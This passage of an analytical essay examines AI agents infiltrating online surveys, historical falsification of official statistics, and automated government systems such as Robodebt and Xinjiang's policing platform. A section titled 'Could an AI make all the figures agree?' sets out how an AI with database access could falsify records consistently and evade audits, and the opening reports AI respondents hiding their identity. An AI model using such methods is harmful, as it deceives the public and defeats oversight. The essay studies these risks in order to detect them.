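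### When an AI system answers the survey

AI systems can now fill in online surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that answered coherently as an invented person and passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. He also found that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign.

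National polls were very close that week, but a small fall in wellbeing is just as easy to hide. Suppose that the mean in a survey of 1,000 people has dropped from 6 to 5.88. Adding 30 fake respondents who all answer 10 brings it back to 6:

$$\frac{1000 \times 5.88 + 30 \times 10}{1030} = 6.$$

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a questionnaire is much easier than getting into a real survey panel and staying there. Survey companies track accounts over time and check devices, and Westwood didn't test whether his system could get past these safeguards. He also withheld his code, so others can't check his results. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One member of the group works for Prolific, a survey company, and another used to advise it.

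Estimates of how often AI already answers online surveys vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific, which flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 per cent from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed to Prolific's financial interest and said that outsiders couldn't verify its detection tool. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, then tested seven platforms with methods they had first tried on people in person. The share of respondents who failed ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 per cent of the verified humans. Some who failed may have been people pasting in text from elsewhere. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers in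 July 2026.

Contamination on this scale can change results. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, against 0.86 among verified humans. Removing the suspicious responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Even 6 per cent contamination would be a serious problem for anyone looking for a mistreated 2 per cent, because fake respondents could outnumber the victims three to one.

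In the experiments of *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents that operate a web browser often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys not meant for them. But Westwood's system hid its identity when he told it to. Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent from a designer who knew all their tests, and none caught it. They find some comfort in the cost, which was $6.23 per survey when participants earned $1. This would deter someone who fills in surveys for money, but not a government, which could run the 30 fake respondents in the example for about $190.

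The government would still have to get them into the sample. Westwood thinks that surveys which recruit people from randomly drawn home addresses are probably immune, and Gallup's telephone and face-to-face interviews are much less exposed than an online panel that anyone can join. The risk is greater for cheap online surveys, which an administration might prefer because they produce results every week.

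Online surveys could require respondents to prove they are real people, for example with a video or an eye scan. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) say that checks like these may be necessary, but that each one adds surveillance. Undocumented workers, political minorities and anyone else with a reason to stay off a register would be the most likely to refuse. In a country that mistreats such people, a survey with strict identity checks could exclude every fake respondent and still miss most of the victims.

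## How have authoritarian governments falsified their statistics, and what exposed them?

Governments have hidden unwelcome statistics by inventing numbers, moving cases into categories that nobody watches, stopping publication of a series, and punishing the people who compile the figures. The known cases are a biased sample because they exclude falsehoods that nobody caught, but they still show where falsifiers usually make mistakes.

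### The Soviet census of 1937

Soviet enumerators counted the population on the night of 6 January 1937. The previous census, in December 1926, had found 147 million people, and Stalin said in 1935 that the population was growing by about 3 million a year. Growth at that rate since 1926 would have brought the population to roughly 177 million, but the enumerators found 162 million.

The shortfall was dangerous because population totals have to satisfy an identity:

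$$P_{1937} = P_{1926} + \text{births} - \text{deaths} + \text{net immigration}.$$

Anyone with both population totals and a rough idea of births and migration could work out roughly how many people had died. Falling birth rates and the flight of Kazakh herders abroad explain part of the missing 15 million. But at least 5 million people had died in the famine of 1932–33, which the government denied, and registrars had never recorded many of those deaths.

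In September 1937 the government declared the census defective and suppressed the results. The secret police arrested its organisers and shot several of them, including Olimpii Kvitkin, who had directed the count, and Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistical agency. After the executions, their successors knew without being told that a low total was dangerous. They held another census in January 1939 and published a total of 170.6 million, which demographers who later worked in the archives think was too high by about 2 or 3 million.

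The inflated total did not hide all of the excess deaths. Working abroad in the 1940s, the demographer Frank Lorimer compared the 1926 and 1939 censuses and estimated that about 5 million more people had died in between than normal mortality would explain. The 1937 returns survived in the archives, and Soviet researchers published them half a century later, after the government relaxed its censorship.

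Elected governments have punished statisticians too, though less brutally. In 2007 Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index, and it later fined private economists who published their own estimates of inflation. Supermarkets still had to tell customers their prices, so the economist Alberto Cavallo could collect them from the stores' websites. He found that they were rising nearly three times as fast as the official index.

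### Checking GDP from space

GDP is easier to inflate than a population total because hardly anyone outside the statistical office can check it. Economists have therefore compared reported GDP with the light that satellites record at night. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and the statistical office can't alter the satellite images.

The best-known comparison is by Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?* It covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, and it turns on an elasticity, the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1 per cent change in light. Suppose that true growth is $\beta$ times the growth in light, and that a government multiplies true growth by $1 + \sigma$ before publishing it. Then

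$$\text{reported growth} = (1+\sigma)\,\beta \times \text{growth in light}.$$

Earlier researchers found $\beta = 0.3$ across 188 countries. At that value, when light increases by 10 per cent, an honest government reports growth of 3 per cent, and a dishonest one with $\sigma = 0.35$ reports 4.05 per cent. On a graph of reported GDP against light, the dishonest government has the steeper line.

Martinez found that autocracies do have steeper lines, and estimates that they overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so that true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. Compounded over 20 years, this would make an economy that had grown by 49 per cent appear to have grown by 70 per cent.

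The method tracks changes within each country, so it isn't affected if one country always uses more light than another at the same income. But if growth produces less extra light in autocracies, their honest GDP figures could look exaggerated. A country whose growth came from mines, or from offices that close at six, could truthfully report a large rise in GDP with very little extra light.

Martinez tested several such explanations. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), the steeper slope remained after adjustments for the mix of industries, urbanisation, access to electricity, the quality of the statistical office and changes of satellite. The pattern of the exaggeration is more persuasive still, because it is hard to see why differences in street lighting would follow the incentives to lie so closely. The exaggeration appears in investment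 and government spending, which rest on the government's own records, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys or trading partners can check. It is larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries, it appears only after national income has passed the level at which they lose access to World Bank grants and cheap loans. Below that level, looking richer could lose them this funding.

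The size of the exaggeration is much less certain than its direction. The draft put it at 15 to 30 per cent in the most authoritarian regimes, using a somewhat different set of countries and years. Later work on night lights gives more reason for caution. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) shows that the elasticity varies with the size of the areas compared, how urban they are, the period and the satellite. In the United States, light has been declining while GDP grows. The satellites record at about 1.30 or 3 in the morning, long after most people have finished shopping and eating out. Growth shows up mainly as newly lit land and hardly at all as brighter light in places already lit. Gibson and colleagues also reran an influential earlier analysis without crediting light for year-to-year trends that all countries shared, and the share of the variation in GDP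 that light explained fell from 77 to 21 per cent.

Martinez mostly used an older satellite series that ended in 2013. Another paper by Gibson describes that series as blurred, poorly calibrated and unable to distinguish bright places from very bright ones, and found that newer data had 80 per cent more predictive power for the GDP of European regions. Regan (2025) corrected several of these faults and built a comparable series from 1992 to 2023, so it should be possible to repeat the test on better data. These criticisms are not aimed at Martinez, and the faults could explain away the result only if they distorted autocracies more than democracies, and investment figures more than import figures.

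Magee and Doces (2015), in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, used a simpler method. They found that, for the same increase in night-time light, dictatorships reported 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more growth a year than democracies. Martinez's 35 per cent exaggeration falls inside that range when true growth is between about 1.4 and 4.3 per cent. The two estimates diverge when true growth is zero, because adding a percentage point produces reported growth, while multiplying zero by 1.35 does not. A constant multiplier would also make governments exaggerate their recessions, so it can only describe an average. Martinez objects to the simpler method because dictatorships might just electrify at a different rate as they grow.

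Neither method is precise enough to show that a particular country falsified its figures. Martinez's draft lowers China's growth between 1992 and 2008 from a factor of more than 3 to about 2.4, but it also cites several studies that found no manipulation in China's figures or suggested that they understated growth. Even honest GDP figures can be very uncertain. Goes points out that the World Bank has published four different growth rates for Equatorial Guinea in 2000, ranging from 1.47 to 18.2 per cent. Democratic governments can also be tempted to overstate growth. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) compares democracies' reported growth with night lights, and finds that overstating it by 1 per cent tends to precede a rise of about 0.5 per cent in the share of voters who intend to support the government.

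Simpler arithmetic exposed inflated GDP figures in China's provinces. Provincial GDPs should add up to national GDP, but in 2012 they totaled about 57.7 trillion yuan, while the national figure was 51.9 trillion. Part of the gap arose because two provinces could both count a firm that operated in each, but part of it came from false reporting. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that officials there had faked fiscal figures from 2011 to 2014, and the province's reported GDP for 2016 was more than a fifth lower than for 2015. The national statistical office has since taken over the calculation of provincial GDP.

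Publicity may also restrain local officials. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) ranks Chinese cities by light and by reported GDP. A city that ranks 40th for light but 25th for GDP has a gap of 15 places, a sign that its reported GDP may be inflated. Such gaps tend to be smaller where social media articles about GDP contain specific economic data, but articles without data show no such association.

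Martinez said in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that dictatorships can make conditions look better than they are, but that "a catastrophe is hard to hide", and gave Venezuela's economic collapse as an example. That is probably right about an economic collapse, which people notice in the shops, but a quiet catastrophe by definition has no visible breakdown to contradict the figures.

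### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

From 2000, large Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index, and the government called any day at or below 100 a "blue-sky day". From 2003, a city needed at least 80 per cent blue-sky days to qualify for a national environmental award, a threshold that rose to 85 per cent in 2007. Officials' performance evaluations also depended on the index. A reading of 101 rather than 100 therefore counted against a city, although nobody could feel the difference.

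Real pollution varies smoothly, so days just above 100 should be nearly as common as days just below it. If a city reports 30 days between 96 and 100 and only five between 101 and 105, somebody has probably lowered some of the readings. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* looks for such a drop in data from 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009. It finds one at 100, and the drop gets larger after 2003, when the award began to depend on that threshold.

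Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, found a suspicious break at the cut-off for a blue-sky day in about half of the cities' daily readings of coarse particles (PM10) from 2001 to 2010. The dubious readings tended to fall on days when they would be hardest to detect, which counts against an innocent explanation such as rounding, since rounding would happen on all kinds of days. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of its reported blue-sky days each year, or 11 to 45 days in a year with 270 of them.

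Searching for cliffs can catch only officials who make small changes near the threshold. One who turned a reading of 180 into 70 would leave no cluster at 100. The extent of the problem became clearer in the early 2010s, when the central government installed monitors that sent their readings straight to Beijing, so local officials couldn't adjust them. Cities switched on different dates, which let economists compare readings just before and just after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no matching jump, so the air had not suddenly got worse. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased, which suggests that people had protected themselves less than they would have with accurate figures. Some of the 35 per cent may reflect poor equipment and careless work at the old stations,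 but random errors would have made readings too high about as often as too low.

Automation shifted the cheating from altering recorded figures to tampering with sensors. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the air intakes of monitoring stations, and officials in Linfen later interfered with their city's stations about a hundred times. The instruments accurately measured the air that reached them. Courts jailed people in both cities.

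### Reclassifying crimes and deaths

Officials can also reclassify events without changing the total. In US cities, much of the pressure to do this came from CompStat, which New York's police introduced in 1994 and many other departments copied. Under CompStat, senior officers use weekly crime figures to set targets and question local commanders about them in often combative meetings.

Researchers usually see only the altered records, but Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, found a way to detect manipulation in American police data. Police can mark a reported crime as "unfounded" if they conclude that it never happened, and the FBI publishes how often they do so. Many people wrongly believe that false reports of rape are common, so an officer can dismiss a rape this way without attracting much attention. Eckhouse compared 47 police departments before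 and after they adopted CompStat, using data from 1990 to 2013. The share of rapes marked as unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points, or 28 per cent of its average level.

Better record-keeping might have had the same effect, so Eckhouse ran the same test on car thefts and murders. Police have no ready excuse for dismissing large numbers of car theft reports, although some people file false ones to claim insurance. Neither crime showed any meaningful change. Adopting CompStat was also associated with at least 3,500 extra arrests for minor offences per city each year and no fall in serious crime. The cities didn't adopt it at random, and Eckhouse acknowledges that some unmeasured political change could have happened at the same time.

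Eckhouse's model explains why even conscientious officers might respond like this. Suppose an officer values a long investigation at 5 and a day of minor arrests at 4. There is a 50 per cent chance that a supervisor will check on progress and a 75 per cent chance that the investigation will have produced nothing by then. If having nothing to show costs the officer 4, the expected penalty is

$$0.5 \times 0.75 \times 4 = 1.5,$$

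which brings the investigation down to 3.5. The officer makes the arrests. Relabelling a crime is attractive for the same reason, since it reliably produces a better number by Friday.

Most relabelling leaves no trace in national data. In 2002 New York police recorded a series of sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as trespassing and other misdemeanours. Nobody spotted the pattern until the attacker confessed and a detective went back through the precinct's complaints. In Chicago, a woman's body lay naked in an abandoned warehouse, with signs that someone had tied her to a chair and gagged her. Police classified the case as a "noncriminal death investigation" and journalists later uncovered it. Other journalists found nearly 1,200 violent crimes in Los Angeles that police had recorded as minor. The journalists had to read individual files, which would be too slow for a whole country.

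Covid deaths were easier to check, because a government that blames a death on heart disease still has to record the death. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above the normal level, regardless of their recorded cause. If a region normally has 10,000 deaths a month and records 14,000, it has 4,000 excess deaths. Countries reported 5.4 million Covid deaths for 2020 and 2021, while the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for the same period.

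By the end of 2021, the Russian government's Covid task force had reported about 310,000 deaths, while the WHO estimated about 1.07 million excess deaths. The WHO's figure drew on data from Russia's own statistical agency, which kept publishing total deaths. China's own yearbooks similarly let outsiders follow the collapse of births in Xinjiang. Belarus avoided this kind of exposure by stopping the release of its total deaths during 2020.

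A large gap between reported and estimated deaths doesn't prove that anyone lied. India reported about 480,000 deaths and the WHO estimated 4.7 million, but many Indians die at home without a test or a medical certificate, and India's government disputed the WHO's model. The expected number of deaths is also an estimate. The WHO cut its excess-death figure for Germany from 195,000 to 122,000 after finding a fault in how it had calculated expected deaths. Excess deaths also include people who died because hospitals were full. A government's response to the gap is more revealing. In 2021, Peru set up a panel to review its records and then raised its death toll from about 69,000 to 181,000.

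After China lifted its Covid restrictions in December 2022, officials at first counted only deaths from respiratory failure as Covid deaths, and later reported about 83,000 deaths in hospital over two months. Zhejiang province, which has less than 5 per cent of China's people, then reported 171,000 cremations for the first quarter of 2023, compared with 99,000 a year earlier. It seems that nobody had thought of cremations as a Covid statistic, and the figure was soon taken down.

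### When a series stops

Soviet infant mortality had fallen for decades, and the government liked to publish the rate. The official rate then rose from 22.9 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 27.9 in 1974, after which the government stopped publishing it. In *Rising Infant Mortality in the USSR in the 1970s* (1980), Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach used the scattered data that remained to estimate that the rate had reached about 31 by 1976. They blamed, among other things, poor maternal health, crowded nurseries and influenza epidemics.

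The published rates already understated infant mortality because the Soviet definition of a birth excluded very premature babies who died within a week. Officials counted neither the birth nor the death. If 30 of 1,000 babies die and five of those 30 fall into this category, leaving the five out of both counts lowers the rate from 30 to 25.1 deaths per 1,000 births.

Other demographers, including Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver, replied that part of the rise came from better registration. In rural Central Asia, many families had not reported infant deaths. If 50 babies die in a district each year, and registrars record 25 of the deaths one year and 40 a few years later, the official rate rises by 60 per cent even though actual mortality is unchanged. A growing share of Soviet children were also born in Central Asia, where mortality was higher, which would raise the national average even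 if no region got worse. In Russia, where registration was better, the rate rose much less. Figures that the government released in the late 1980s put the Soviet rate at 30.6 in 1975, so Davis and Feshbach were about right on the official measure. Demographers still dispute how much of the increase was real.

When a government stops publishing a statistic, readers have reason to suspect that the figure is bad. Suppose they know that a rate lies between 20 and 40, and that the government publishes it only when it is below 30. If the government doesn't publish, readers can infer that the rate is between 30 and 40, and they will guess 35. A government with a rate of 31 would therefore do better to publish, but once such governments do, readers will guess an even higher rate for those that stay silent. If this continues, only the worst figures stay secret. The argument assumes that readers know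 the figure exists and have no other explanation for its absence, such as a budget cut. The Soviet case shows another limit, because if better registration did explain much of the rise, the government had a respectable excuse for the figures and still chose not to publish them.

China's statistical office suspended its youth unemployment series in August 2023, after the rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3 per cent in June. It resumed the series in January 2024, reporting a rate of 14.9 per cent under a new definition that excluded students. There are decent arguments for excluding students who want part-time work, but the timing invited suspicion. The new rate rose above 18 per cent later that year, so the change didn't hide the problem for long.

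### Could an AI make all the figures agree?

Most of these falsehoods came to light because two records disagreed. The people who altered one record didn't know about the other, couldn't reach it, or belonged to a rival office. An AI system with access to every government database would have none of these difficulties. No government is known to have used such a system to falsify records, so the table's last column and the argument that follows are inference.

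| What exposed the falsehood | Cases | What a coordinated forger would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A total that didn't add up | Soviet population, provincial GDP, Covid deaths | Adjust all the related series together |
| A pattern that honest data would lack | Blue-sky days, "unfounded" rapes | Alter the data smoothly |
| A series that stopped | Soviet infant mortality, Chinese youth unemployment | Keep publishing plausible numbers |
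| A physical or commercial trace | Night lights, satellite haze, supermarket prices | Change the trace, or control whoever records it |
| A later count or an old file | The 1937 returns, Peru's review, police complaints | Control future counts and rewrite the archives |

The first three checks would probably be easy to defeat. To hide a million deaths, the system could remove the dead from the population register, the pension rolls and the cremation records, and invent enough emigrants to make the totals balance. To report more blue-sky days, it could multiply every pollution reading by 0.8. Days with a true reading of up to 125 would then meet a limit of 100, without a suspicious drop in the number of days just above the limit. It would also never have to suspend an embarrassing series, because it could always supply a believable next value, so the absence of gaps would no longer be reassuring.

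Physical traces are harder to fake, particularly when somebody abroad records them. A government could light up empty roads, and the finding that satellites respond mainly to newly lit land suggests that this might work. But it would cost money, and the government would also need to fake traffic, fuel deliveries and matching customs records in other countries. Commercial traces are easier to fake. An AI system that ran a supermarket's website could show one price to shoppers and another to a program that collects prices.

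Whether a later count exposes false statistics depends on politics. The 1937 Soviet census returns became public because they survived on paper and, above all, because a later Soviet leadership let people see them. An AI system that ran the next census could make it agree with the last one and edit the digital archive to match. If people had permanently lost their influence over government, a more open leadership might never follow. Copies on paper or in other countries would help if somebody had made them before the editing began.

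Investigators could also use AI to look for traces that the forger had overlooked, for example by collecting prices in every town or counting new graves in satellite images. But a single mismatch would prove little, because honest statisticians can disagree about Equatorial Guinea's growth by 17 percentage points, and a forger could pass off most discrepancies as ordinary error. Independent auditors with the right to visit places and question people could settle some of those arguments. Satellite images could show a new prison, but many of the harms in an AI-run order, such as denying prisoners a hearing, would leave hardly any physical trace.

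## What did official figures show when automated systems wronged people?

A government can wrong hundreds of thousands of people without falsifying any statistics. In the 2010s, automated systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan helped officials demand money from people who owed little or nothing. Another system helped police in Xinjiang, China, choose whom to detain. The officials in charge had figures that made each system look successful, but other figures, sometimes held in the same offices, pointed to serious harm.

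### How Robodebt created false debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for each job, often covering a whole year. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the department asked for an explanation, and anyone who couldn't explain the difference could end up with a debt.

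Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, then stops work to study. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a student benefit of $500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $400. She is entitled to all of it. The software spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights and concludes that she earned $1,000 in each of them, so it calculates an overpayment of

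$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1000 - 400) = \$3{,}900.$$

The early system automatically added a 10 per cent recovery fee if someone didn't respond, which brings her bill to $4,290. The amounts are invented, but the pattern matches that of Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explained on Austaxpolicy that Amato had worked full-time for six months and claimed a student benefit only afterwards.

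Averaging could also err in a claimant's favour, though this did not help the people with false debts. Someone on the same benefit who earned $800 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose $200 of benefit every second fortnight, but their average income of $400 a fortnight implies no reduction.

Whiteford analysed government data for the royal commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. Among people who had earnings while on benefits, fewer than 3 per cent of young people, about 5 per cent of unemployed people and 5 to 10 per cent of parents had a stable income throughout the year. The method was therefore unreliable for nearly everyone it applied to.

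According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

### The figures that ministers watched

In the 2015 budget, the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly through Robodebt. Planned savings later reached $4.7 billion, but the scheme delivered only $406 million and cost $971 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. It lost about $565 million even by the government's own accounting. While the scheme ran, though, a false debt counted as much toward the expected savings as a genuine one.

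The department also had a success rate that seemed reassuring. About 80 per cent of the first letters it sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate, which the department denied. The 80 per cent should have worried critics more, because the software could raise an averaged debt against someone who had not replied, and that debt then counted as confirmation that the letter had been justified. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients had not responded to the department's attempts to contact them, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

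The department had a much better figure before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. Some differences may have been small, but the royal commission concluded that averaging overwhelmingly gave the wrong result. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, also warned that year that averaging might not comply with the law. Officials responded by not mentioning averaging in the proposal they sent to Cabinet.

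The scheme would hardly have shown up in national indicators, since its victims made up about 1.7 per cent of Australians and the false debts came to roughly 0.02 per cent of GDP over the same years. It was a small part even of the department's own debt statistics, because the new online system accounted for only 8 per cent of the people who received debt notices in 2016.

### The checks that failed to stop it

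Australia's ombudsman, tribunal and free press all encountered the problem early. The acting ombudsman, Glenn (2017), reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the department expected to carry out 783,000 reviews in a year, compared with about 20,000 under the manual process. His office received 331 complaints about the online system between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. That was few compared with the 126,571 people who had received debt notices from the system in 2016. The trend was more alarming, with monthly contacts about the welfare agency as a whole rising by 87 per cent between July 2016 and January 2017.

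Glenn criticised the letters for not explaining averaging and recommended a full evaluation before the system expanded. But he was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". The student's $3,900 bill would meet that standard, because the software had correctly applied its formula to her annual income and DHS lacked the information that would have shown she owed nothing.

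He had also relied on an assurance from the Department of Social Services that the scheme was lawful. Its officials had at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then gave it to him along with a false explanation of how the scheme had changed. His independent investigation should have exposed the problem, but it helped to prolong it because both departments later cited his report to defend the scheme.

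The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn individual welfare decisions, repeatedly ruled against averaging. In one March 2017 decision, it held that basing a debt on averaging alone was unlawful. The department did not change its practice or appeal to a court, which could have settled the question. The royal commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions and learning from them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites this failure in *Learning from merits review* (2024) to argue for better procedures across government.

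A further warning came in 2018, when Terry Carney, a law professor who had decided some of these cases, published an article questioning the legal basis of the debts. Later that year the Department of Social Services obtained and paid for draft advice from an outside law firm, but never had it finalised. When a claimant named Masterton sued in February 2019, officials recalculated her debt within days. The government then tried to avoid a ruling on averaging, both in her case and in the one Amato brought in June. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, gave an opinion that led ministers to stop raising debts solely by averaging. They did so on 19 November, more than two and a half years after the tribunal's March 2017 decision.

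In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation for Robodebt, on top of $112 million from a settlement in 2021. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS, which makes an average of $3,800 each before a litigation funder takes its commission. Some will choose fixed payments of $1,000 or $1,750, which are expected by March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual assessment will probably wait until mid-2028. The settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Nobody knows how many people killed themselves because of the scheme. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had, and was confident there were others.

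### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. MiDAS often made much the same mistake as Robodebt by averaging a worker's wages over a three-month quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through could appear to have been earning while unemployed.

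The consequences were harsher than in Australia because the state treated these discrepancies as fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefit, and some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The money made the system look productive, as the agency's penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

Michigan's state auditor found that fraud findings were upheld on only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that in 2014 the unemployment agency hadn't properly notified the people it accused, so many of them could not appeal in time.

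Local journalists had been reporting on wrongly accused claimants for about a year before the auditor's April 2016 report, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Claimants had also begun to sue. In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. A state review later found that 93 per cent of the automated findings it examined were wrong. In another review, staff had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings (47.5 per cent) by May 2017, and 72 per cent of those reversals involved averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The reviews covered different cases, so neither rate necessarily applies to all 53,633.

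Michigan said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the software caused less of the harm. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefits and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. The model learned from past cases, and one of its inputs was whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff could not see why an application had scored high.

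People decided what happened next. If parents had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill themselves, or couldn't produce a document, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family could owe tens of thousands of euros over a minor error. Many victims lost their benefits because investigators suspected their childminding agency and stopped payments to all its clients, not because the risk model had selected them. Fixing the algorithm would therefore have left much of the injustice in place.

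The government was under pressure to crack down on benefit fraud after a scandal in 2013, and it expected the anti-fraud work to cover its own costs. Money recovered from families looked like a return on that investment, whether they had cheated or only lost a receipt. The tax authority could have shown how often small errors led to full repayment demands by counting those demands by the size of the original error, but it had little reason to do so.

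Appeals didn't reveal it either. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so a family could lose its appeal even when its mistake was trivial. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017. The scandal became widely known through a lawyer for some of the parents, reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL, and two members of parliament who kept asking for documents.

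According to the Dutch government's response to a later inquiry, a parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The later inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, blamed all three branches of the state, including the courts. A speech marking the report's delivery acknowledged that there had been warning signs but nobody had acted on them (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000.

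### Xinjiang's policing platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform served a policy of deliberate repression. According to SecurityWeek, it combined data from facial-recognition cameras, police checkpoints, bank records, home visits and devices that detect nearby phones. It flagged people as potential threats, and officials investigated them. Some of those people went to political education camps, as Human Rights Watch first reported in 2018.

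Human Rights Watch's *China* (2019) examines the code of a phone app that officers used to communicate with the platform. The app treated people as suspicious if they used too much electricity, avoided the front door or rarely socialised with neighbours. None of these is a crime, so a system that detected them with perfect accuracy would still have sent innocent people to the police.

According to a leaked bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds lost their liberty. The officials treated these numbers as a record of work completed. Experts cited by the United Nations thought that as many as a million people were in the camps, in a region with about 13 million Turkic Muslims.

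Two of Xinjiang's public indicators looked good and gave no sign of the camps. Official GDP grew by 7.6 per cent in 2017, 6.1 per cent in 2018 and 6.2 per cent in 2019. The government also reported no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016, after several years of deadly ones.

Other official figures revealed much more. Xinjiang has less than 2 per cent of China's population but accounted for about 21 per cent of the country's criminal arrests in 2017. Its courts sentenced about 99,000 people that year and 133,000 in 2018, then published no figure for 2019. Prosecutors later disclosed that they had charged about 540,000 people since 2017. These totals left out most camp detainees, because the camps operated outside the criminal courts.

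Xinjiang's birth rate fell from 15.9 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019, while the national rate fell by about a sixth. Researchers and journalists linked Xinjiang's decline to detention, sterilisation, compulsory contraception and heavy penalties for having too many children. The decline was easy to miss in national statistics because it amounted to roughly 180,000 fewer births a year, about 1 per cent of all births in China.

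China's government says that the camps were vocational training centres for preventing terrorism and that everyone in them had "graduated" by December 2019. It attributes the fall in births to later marriage, the decline of religious extremism and equal enforcement of birth limits, which had previously allowed Uyghurs more children than the Han majority. It also points out that Xinjiang's Uyghur population grew by 16 per cent between the 2010 and 2020 censuses.

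Stricter enforcement could explain part of the fall, but later marriage would not normally halve a birth rate in two years. The census figure is also inconclusive, because a population that grew by 1.8 per cent a year for seven years and then by 0.85 per cent for three would still end the decade 16 per cent larger. Most of the growth happened before the mass detentions began, so the ten-year total does not show what happened afterwards.

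### When success is a count of the harm

| System | What its owners counted as success | What pointed to the harm | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Savings, and letters that led to debts | 95% of averaged debts differed from manual ones | Claimants, journalists, tribunal members and lawsuits |
| MiDAS | Fraud findings and penalties | Only 8% of appeals upheld the finding | Local journalists, lawsuits and the state auditor |
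| Dutch childcare benefits | Money recovered from suspected fraud | Full repayment demands over minor errors | A parents' lawyer, journalists and members of parliament |
| Xinjiang's platform | Suspicious people found and dealt with | Arrests, and a halved birth rate | Former detainees, relatives abroad, researchers and leaks |

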